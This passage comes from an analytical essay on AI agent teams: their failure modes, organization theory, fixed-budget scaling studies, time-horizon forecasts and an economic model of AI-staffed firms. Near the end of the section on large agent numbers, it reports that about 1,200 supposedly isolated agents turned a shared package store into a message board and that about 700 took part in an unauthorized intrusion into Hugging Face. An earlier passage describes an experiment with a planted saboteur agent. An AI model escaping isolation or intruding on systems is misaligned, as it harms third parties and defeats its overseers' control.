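In Imas and colleagues' summary, the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. A single agent might have failed on the same tasks, so this range alone can't show that AI teams don't work, though people often cite it as evidence that they don't. Some of the 14 kinds of failure also don't depend on working in a team. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists among them repeating a step, losing track of the conversation and acting against one's own reasoning, all of which a lone agent can do. Others, such as withholding information or ignoring a colleague's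 input, require at least two agents.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all these failures, because even capable members can fail in a badly designed organization. In the early version, clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either. Better models should still help with some failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing such systems, includes an unusually bad case in which a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, ran the AgentVerse system. On two sets of questions, more than half of the failures were format errors. For example, the system had to recruit a set number of agents, and the model didn't write the list in the required form, so a weakness in the model's competence looked like a failure of teamwork.

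*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revises the earlier list of failures for agents that each keep private information, as agents belonging to different companies would. It drops three failures that require a shared process: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. It also adds new ones. For instance, a team may never discover that one of its members has the ability it needs, which is close to Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge.

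None of these lists can show how often a given mistake ruins a team's work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, analyses only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Agents in teams that reach the right answer may ignore each other just as often.

### Does organization theory apply to AI teams?

Management scholars have also used this kind of evidence. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal has to solve the same universal problems, whatever its members are. A well-known list by Phanish Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig (2014) has four: dividing up the task, allocating the parts, rewarding the members and getting information to them. For example, an agent that oversteps its role has an allocation problem, and one that doesn't share a finding has an information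 problem. The INSEAD researchers could sort a catalogue of failures from 1,642 traces almost perfectly into the universal problems of organizing.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the categories are broad. If every group with a goal must face these problems, almost any group failure will fall under one of them. The result still gives designers a reason to look at what human organizations have tried, but it doesn't show that the same remedies will work. The INSEAD researchers say that the feasible solutions remain to be discovered.

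Liu argues that AI teams need their own theory. He considers them only a "partial organizational analogue" because trust, identity and professional duty hold human organizations together, while AI teams rely on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. For example, a reviewer in a law firm may object to a contract because her reputation is at stake, whereas an AI reviewer would object because of its instructions and tools, and a developer could reset it soon afterwards.

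At the centre of Liu's theory is the cost of keeping information usable as it moves between agents, which he calls contextual transaction cost. It includes the extra text the agents must process, what they lose by summarising, and the effort of checking. Adding agents pays only if

$$\Delta G_s + \Delta G_p + \Delta G_d + \Delta G_v > \Delta CTC + \Delta K + \Delta R_g$$

One theory made for AI compares the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification with the contextual transaction cost, the cost of computing and the risk of losing control over the work. Coase compared the costs of managing with the costs of using markets in much the same way, so even a theory made for AI borrows a good deal from the theory of human organizations.

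Liu tested the idea by simulating 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization and running real language models on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and literature synthesis. Forms that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers, debates between like-minded agents and extra checking. Teams did better when they worked from a shared record and adapted their structure to the task. Liu presents these results as evidence about mechanisms, and they don't show how common each outcome is among real AI teams.

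Both sides accept that AI teams have to divide work and share information, but they disagree about how well human solutions would work for them. For a threat model, organization theory is therefore a fair guide to where an AI team might break down, but a poor guide to how large one could become. Estimates of a manager's ideal number of direct reports, for example, reflect the limits of human attention.

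### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

The most useful comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams of up to four agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so that any difference would come from how the agents worked together. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team design.

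The teams had one of four designs. In a centralized team, a coordinator handed out work and checked it. In an independent team, agents worked without contact, and the system joined their outputs. In the other two designs, agents talked to one another directly, with a coordinator in one and without in the other. The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the team designs.

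| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but the results varied very widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single agent searched one source after another and didn't look widely enough.

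Planning in Minecraft is largely serial, and every team design did 39% to 70% worse at it than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team's messages took up budget that a single agent would have used to think.

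Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. The larger number is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produced. People often quote it as if the teams made 17 times as many mistakes, but independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the statistical analysis, error amplification had no significant effect on success once the other measures of coordination were included.

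The results also suggest that better models may gain less from working in teams. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower performance. A task that a team does better this year may therefore be done better by a single agent next year. There were exceptions. Teams whose members talked directly to one another gained 6% on the office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, although it picks the best design for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

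Kim and colleagues later extended the study from four sets of tasks to six. The broad pattern held, and the ranking of designs stayed consistent on newer models that they hadn't used to fit the formula. But the evidence weakened for one explanation, that the burden of communication does the most harm on tasks with many tools. The effect was clear with four sets but no longer statistically significant with six. The two new sets used only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences in their results mean little.

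The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the experiment unlike hiring. A firm that hires three more people gets three more people's working hours, whereas each of Kim and colleagues' teams had to share one agent's budget. The losses in Minecraft show that dividing the same effort among more agents can hurt performance, but not what would happen if each agent had a full budget.

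### Can a team follow its best member?

A good team should be able to at least match its best member by letting that member decide. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI teams can. Four agents of equal status discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In some experiments, teams of AI agents did exercises that psychologists have long used with people. In one, a team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the reasoning of NASA's experts. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's own, and 82% more when they told the team which agent was the expert. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

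The transcripts show why. In one, the expert said a heating unit should stay low on the list because the team would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Error relative to the expert also increased as teams grew from two to four to eight agents.

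These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small models even in 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The last column of the table shows how a team would score if it always followed whichever member had the right answer.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | Ideal team |
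|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The study's best-known result is that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their expert. That figure is the relative gap between the ordinary team's 28% and the ideal team's 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. No single model scored 47.5%, because the "expert" there changes from question to question. Ordinary teams scored only slightly below the best single model on four tests, and with 100 questions those differences are too small to mean much. In mathematics, however, they scored more than ten points below it.

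Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests. A real team would rarely have that information for each question, so this result indicates how much teams could gain by judging their colleagues better. Discussion also had some benefit, since ordinary teams scored higher on all five tests than models that reasoned separately and then voted.

When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the survival exercises, the team's ranking hardly suffered, apparently because the other agents' habit of compromise diluted bad advice as it would have diluted good advice. But Xian and colleagues warn that systems of agents are easier to manipulate than single models because one faulty part can affect the rest. Both may be right, because the other three agents in a discussion can outvote a saboteur, but when agents work in sequence, there may be none to outvote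 a saboteur at the first step.

Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrate both weaknesses in agents estimating probabilities. In one, a team dropped a correct minority view because other agents criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

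Pappu and colleagues suspect that models are poor at deferring to experts because companies train them to be agreeable. They didn't compare these models with versions without this training, so the cause remains uncertain. If they are right, changing the training might quickly fix the problem. The newest models in their study and in Kim and colleagues' main experiments date from 2025, so both sets of results may already understate what current teams can do.

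### More agents or longer reasoning?

A developer with more computing power can run more agents or let one agent think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *Swarm scaling* (2026). As Imas and colleagues describe it, adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent think for longer.

If the output of n AI agents grows in proportion to $n^{\gamma}$, the exponent $\gamma$ measures the returns to adding agents. An exponent of 1 would mean that twice as many agents produce twice as much. Ord's experiments put the exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents would produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one agent. In Imas and colleagues' model, an exponent below 1 means that output per agent eventually falls as a firm grows, so AI firms would face a limit on their size, as human firms do.

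Imas and colleagues caution that this probably understates the value of AI teams because it leaves out speed. An agent that reasons 100 times as long will take about 100 times as long to answer, while 100 agents working in parallel could finish in roughly the time one agent normally takes. For a scientist with no deadline, longer reasoning may be the better use of the money. Someone defending a network during an attack might prefer the 100 agents, even if most of their work was redundant.

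### Where large numbers of agents have succeeded

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial success, Anthropic's research system. A lead agent plans the research and starts several others, which search the web at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 running the searches, the system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test.

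Teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment gained at most 9% when they searched the web for information. The tests, models and computing budgets all differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of Anthropic's gain therefore probably came from using more tokens. The team structure still mattered, because each agent had its own context window and together they could read far more than one agent could hold. Anthropic thought the design was a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which in its view includes most coding.

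In September 2026, Anthropic said that in a much larger search, about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. A single agent running day and night would need more than two years to do the same work, which took nearly 20,000 agent-hours. Databases suit this approach because agents can search different parts at once. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

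Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If people told the agents where to look, the case shows what a few scientists can do with 950 AI assistants, but is weaker evidence about whether an AI organization can choose a promising line of research by itself.

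Mathematics has produced the most striking results. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. OpenAI's systems also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. When a computer can check the proofs, a developer can run many attempts and have it reject the bad ones. This removes the need for a good judge, a need that limits how much human groups can gain from having many ideas.

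Many agents working on one problem aren't necessarily an organization. Imas and colleagues say that OpenAI researchers have run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems and still find it hard to make them coordinate productively. Training tends to get stuck with the agents working independently, never learning to divide up the labour. Such a group benefits from making many attempts, like a crowd of people entering the same competition, but gains little from specialisation.

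Agents can coordinate on a large scale, though not always on their assigned task. Imas and colleagues report that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. About 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

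In a September 2026 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, which Imas and colleagues cite, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work competently for a long time. This is one insider's rough estimate, and it depends on what counts as coordination. If 1,000 agents attempt a proof separately and one succeeds, the number of attempts may have been essential even though the agents never worked together. Large numbers of agents could therefore matter a great deal even if Brown is right. But his estimate suggests that AI has so far gained little from division of labour, which accounts for much of what human organizations achieve.

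## How does the comparison change forecasts of AI progress?

A forecast of when AI will match humans depends heavily on which humans the forecaster means and what counts as a match. Raising the standard from one expert to ten thousand can add years to the forecast. How many years depends partly on whether AI reaches that standard through single agents that can handle increasingly long projects or through many agents working at once.

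### Two questions, 69 years apart

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been even further apart, at 2060 and 2164.

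The gap is strange because occupations consist mostly of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do most occupations, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to economic deployment, which it treats as part of full automation. But AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption".

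The two wordings probably brought different things to mind. Someone who reads "every task" may picture separate exercises, such as translating a page or folding a shirt. "Every occupation" suggests a surgeon or a head of department, who has to decide what needs doing and coordinate it with other people's work. If respondents read the questions this way, the second group counted organizational difficulty that the first group left out. But this is a guess about what respondents were thinking, and both questions compared machines with individual workers. The 69-year gap therefore shows how sensitive forecasts are to wording, not how much longer AI would take to match an organization than a person.

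One remedy is to combine the two sets of answers and report a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and finds a 20% chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Clear wording doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In a newer round of the survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

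Members of the public also give very different forecasts depending on the standard. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. AI has to make a great discovery only once, in any field, while most jobs mix different tasks, and many involve physical work or depend on colleagues. The discovery may therefore seem more likely, even though far fewer people can make one than can do an ordinary job.

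### How METR measures time horizons

Surveys collect opinions, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extrapolates from tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its method. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

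$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person takes, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and on 21% of those that take 100 hours.

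In March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or every 196 days according to the long-run trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed harder ones to test newer models. With those harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

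The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length, which ignores the people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the estimates to allow for this and for other uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The true doubling time could still be different if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

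### Extending the trend to ten thousand people

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, the number of months until AI can do a task that takes a person $T$ hours is

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{27}\right)$$

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for ten years works 20,000 hours. That is 9.5 doublings away, which would take about 34 months, until September 2029. Ten thousand people, close to the lower end of the human group in Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, would work 200 million hours in ten years. That is 22.8 doublings away, which would take about 6.8 years, until September 2033. Comparing AI with ten thousand people instead of one therefore moves the forecast about four years later.

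The exact size of the group hardly matters, since 20,000 people instead of 10,000 would add only 3.6 months. If the estimate of today's horizon were 2.3 times too high, both dates would be a little over four months later. The doubling time matters far more. With the older figure of 196 days, a project that takes one person ten years would be about 5.1 years away, and the larger project about 12.2 years away.

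People were making extrapolations of this kind before METR's measurements. In 2023, in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo guessed that the length of task AI could handle would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every 5.4 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, replied that growth would start slowly and then speed up, partly because AI would help with AI research. The shortening of METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 fits Kokotajlo's view. But both were talking about AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, a much harder standard than doing half of METR's tasks.

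Neither September 2029 nor September 2033 is a forecast, partly because hours of work are not the same as elapsed time. One person would need 100,000 years to work 200 million hours, so nobody could time a person on such a task. The ten thousand people would also spend many of those hours in meetings and handovers that a single agent might not need. Hours of work also exclude time spent waiting, such as for the results of a drug trial.

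The 50% success rate is also a problem, because few governments or companies would entrust a ten-year programme to a system that fails half the time. An AI with a 50% chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage project would complete the whole project about once in a thousand attempts.

METR's horizons also come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Over ten years, a research organization must make many such judgements about what is worth doing, and a poor choice in the first year can waste the nine years of work that follow.

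*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides some evidence of how much difference real work makes. It compares estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, AI would reach each milestone on real work about 18 months later than the METR-style estimates imply. Naam finds that the difference is growing, which would mean a longer delay. However, he derived the METR-style figures from the models' scores on other tests, so part of the difference could come from that conversion.

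### Running more copies instead

Many copies of a model could also do an organization's work, and none of them would need a horizon of millions of hours. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the possible number of copies is growing. Each year, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold in a decade, enough to run 10 billion copies for each one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

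A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months also happens to grow almost exactly tenfold a year. A ten-thousandfold increase would therefore take four years, whether in the number of copies or in the length of the tasks one agent can do. But developers already run about a thousand agents on a single problem, so they don't have to start from one copy.

Spending may not keep growing so fast, but even without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Running ten thousand copies would cost as much in 6.6 years as running one does now. They also warn that more advanced models may need much more computing power, and that developers may use a large part of any added computing power for research.

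How soon copies of an AI could do an organization's work depends on how finely people can divide that work. Suppose a developer cuts the 200-million-hour project into equal pieces and gives each piece to an agent that needs nothing from the others. The table shows when a single agent would have a 50% chance of completing pieces of different lengths if METR's trend continued.

| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | Months from November 2026 |
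|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 7.4 million | 0 |
| One month (167 hours) | 1.2 million | 9 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 100,000 | 22 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10,000 | 34 |
| The whole project | 1 | 82 |

If the project divided cleanly into 27-hour pieces, agents could start on it today. A large collection of independent, checkable problems might come close to dividing that way. If nobody could divide the project at all, a single agent would have to do everything, and running copies wouldn't help. If Ngo is right that projects longer than about a year almost always break down into smaller ones, the middle row is the best fit, which gives September 2028. But somebody would still have to specify 100,000 year-long pieces and make the results fit together.

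How well agents work together therefore determines whether more copies or longer horizons would first let a developer do 10,000 times the work of one agent. If output grew in proportion to the number of agents, a developer that could run 1,000 of them would need only ten times as many, which would take about a year. In Toby Ord's experiments, however, the returns to adding agents had an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68. With returns like those, the developer would need between about 760,000 and 215 million agents, which would take between 2.9 and 5.3 years. Making one agent's horizon 10,000 times as long would take four years, so copies would be faster only if the exponent was above about 0.57, which is within Ord's range. These estimates extrapolate a very long way from small experiments, but they show that a modest improvement in how agents work together could change which route is faster.

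Progress on either route also makes the other easier. An agent with a longer time horizon can take on larger pieces of work, which leaves fewer pieces to fit together and fewer places where something can go wrong between them.

A forecast that compares AI with a group can be earlier than one that compares it with an individual. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Despite the name, the comparison is with a group, since a company reaches this standard when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially, two years before METR's trend would reach ten years of one person's work. The group works in a single field, where much of the work is code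 that a computer can test, and the AI side can use as many copies as the company can afford.

That forecast changed quickly, however. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching the standard before 2029. The group changed its view after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the effect could be much smaller. If the estimate is right, though, horizons may start to double faster than every 3.6 months, and both dates from the extrapolation would be too late.

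### Test scores and revenue

Forecasters can check their accuracy on nearer targets. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Some of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of experts and the public. The table shows four forecasts for the end of 2026 that Todd reports, and how early AI passed each one.

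| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd | 32% | 40% at end of 2025 | At least a year |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% | 53% at end of 2025 | At least a year |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |

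On this evidence, forecasts of revenue were more accurate than forecasts of test scores. The table probably understates the difference, because Todd expected higher scores on both tests than most forecasters did, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most overall. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, close to the 97% that Todd had expected for 2030.

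Test scores may be harder to predict than revenue because they often rise slowly, then very fast, and then level off near 100%. Todd admits underestimating what small early gains implied. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller on a chart. Revenue has no such ceiling, and forecasters can start from sales that companies have already made.

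Revenue forecasts have also been wrong, possibly in both directions. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others about very fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Yet across the scenario's quantitative predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. So a forecast can overestimate the pace of AI progress while underestimating revenue.

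Revenue doesn't measure whether AI can do an organization's work, so revenue forecasts don't show that organizational measures are easier to forecast than individual ones. A company that buys an AI assistant for each of its 10,000 employees adds a great deal to AI revenue, but its people still do all the coordinating. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits with AI mainly assisting people so far, though it is easy to forecast no large effect correctly before one has occurred.

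The test scores measure how well AI answers separate questions. None of these forecasts was about how well a thousand agents would carry out a project that needs a thousand people, and no standard test measures this. Todd's results are a good reason to expect individual abilities to arrive sooner than most people predict, but they don't show whether coordination will improve as quickly.

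## When would AI replace whole firms rather than single workers?

AI could displace workers one at a time, as employers find cheaper ways to fill particular jobs. It could also displace a whole workforce at once, if companies staffed by AI agents undercut those staffed by people. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues work out when each would happen. They start with an imaginary economy of 14 people, small enough to follow every job and wage.

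### An economy of 14 people

Six of the people are coders, six are writers and two are coordinators. As in the earlier example, coders and writers each score 9 at their own task and 1 at the other. Coordinators score 1 at both tasks, but they have a coordination score of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else.

A firm needs both skills, and its competence is a harmonic mean,

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

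where $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are the firm's average scores at coding and writing. A lone specialist's competence is therefore 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. Six coders together would still have only 1.8, because they would all be weak at writing.

Output per worker in a firm of $m$ people also depends on its size and on its average coordination, $\bar{y}_*$:

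$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{y}_*-1}$$

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly at first and then levels off at about 5.75. The last term is the strain of working with more colleagues. When average coordination is below 1, this term lowers output per worker as the firm grows.

The best firm size is 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1, which is again 6 for specialists but about 57 for coordinators, whose coordination is 0.97. Each of the two coordinators joins six specialists, which raises the firm's average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to 7. A firm of 57 coordinators isn't possible with only two, and it would be bad at both tasks anyway.

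| How people work | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Six coders, each alone | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| Six coders in one firm | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Six coders and six writers in two balanced firms | 13.8 | 165.3 |
| The same twelve in one firm | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| All fourteen in two firms, with a coordinator in each | 13.0 | 182.0 |
| All fourteen in one firm | 12.5 | 175.7 |

Working alone, a coordinator would produce 2.3 units, the least of anyone in the economy, while a specialist would produce 3.6. But together the coordinators add nearly 17 units to what the twelve specialists produce, or more than 8 per coordinator. An employer who relied on a test of individual skills would rank the coordinators last and not hire them.

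### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of identical copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. The copies are equally good at coding and writing. People who don't take a job get 0.25, so they will work for as little as a quarter of what an AI copy costs. Firms sell in a large market that can absorb almost any amount and a niche market where demand stops at 200 units.

The AI can be one of four kinds:

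- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person's competence and coordination, without beating the best person at every task or exceeding a coordination of 1.
- Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- Supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1 but is not better than the best person at every task.
- ASI is better than everyone at both tasks and has a coordination above 1. This is a different bar from the one in Google DeepMind's definition.

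The table shows one example of each. An unemployed coordinator gets the outside option of 0.25.

| AI | Skill at each task | Coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
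| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

With minimal AGI, each AI copy in a firm of seven produces 4.9 units, far less than a member of a human team. But firms can add copies without limit, and the extra supply lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to 0.20, the cost of AI production. Nobody loses a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%.

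Supercompetent AI produces 35 units per copy, and the price falls to about 0.03. The best size of an AI-only firm stays at 7. Coordinators now earn more than specialists. They move from human teams to working with AI, where a small improvement in coordination raises the output of very productive copies.

Supercooperative AI is no better at coding or writing than minimal AGI, but its output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows. Even at a coordination of 1.05, a firm of about 1,150 copies would produce 13.8 units per copy, the same as a balanced human team produces per worker, and a larger firm would produce more per copy. One very large AI firm therefore takes over the large market. Human teams survive in the niche market, which is too small to support a firm that large. About half of the coordinators' work disappears because AI coordinates better than they do. If coordination improved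 further, the AI firm would eventually shrink, because fewer copies could make everything customers would buy.

With ASI, a giant AI firm again supplies the large market, and both coordinators lose their jobs. The specialists still work in the niche market, in two firms of six, but earn only 0.27. A slightly better outside option would probably end those jobs too. Imas and colleagues say they don't consider what happens if ASI improves further.

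Prices fall along with wages, so in every row of the table a specialist's wage still buys about 14 units of what the firm makes. It would buy much less of anything that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land.

Comparing AI with individual people accounts only for skill, so it can't distinguish minimal AGI from supercooperative AI, or supercompetent AI from ASI. It would also overestimate job losses. With supercompetent AI, all 14 people still have jobs, even though the AI is better than every person at both tasks.

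But comparing organizations on ability alone would lead to the same mistake. A firm of supercompetent AIs produces two and a half times as much per worker as the best human firm, but the human firm survives because its members work for less than half of what an AI copy costs. A firm's cost per unit of output decides whether it survives, and that cost depends on its workers' skill, coordination and pay.

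### Gradual and sudden job losses

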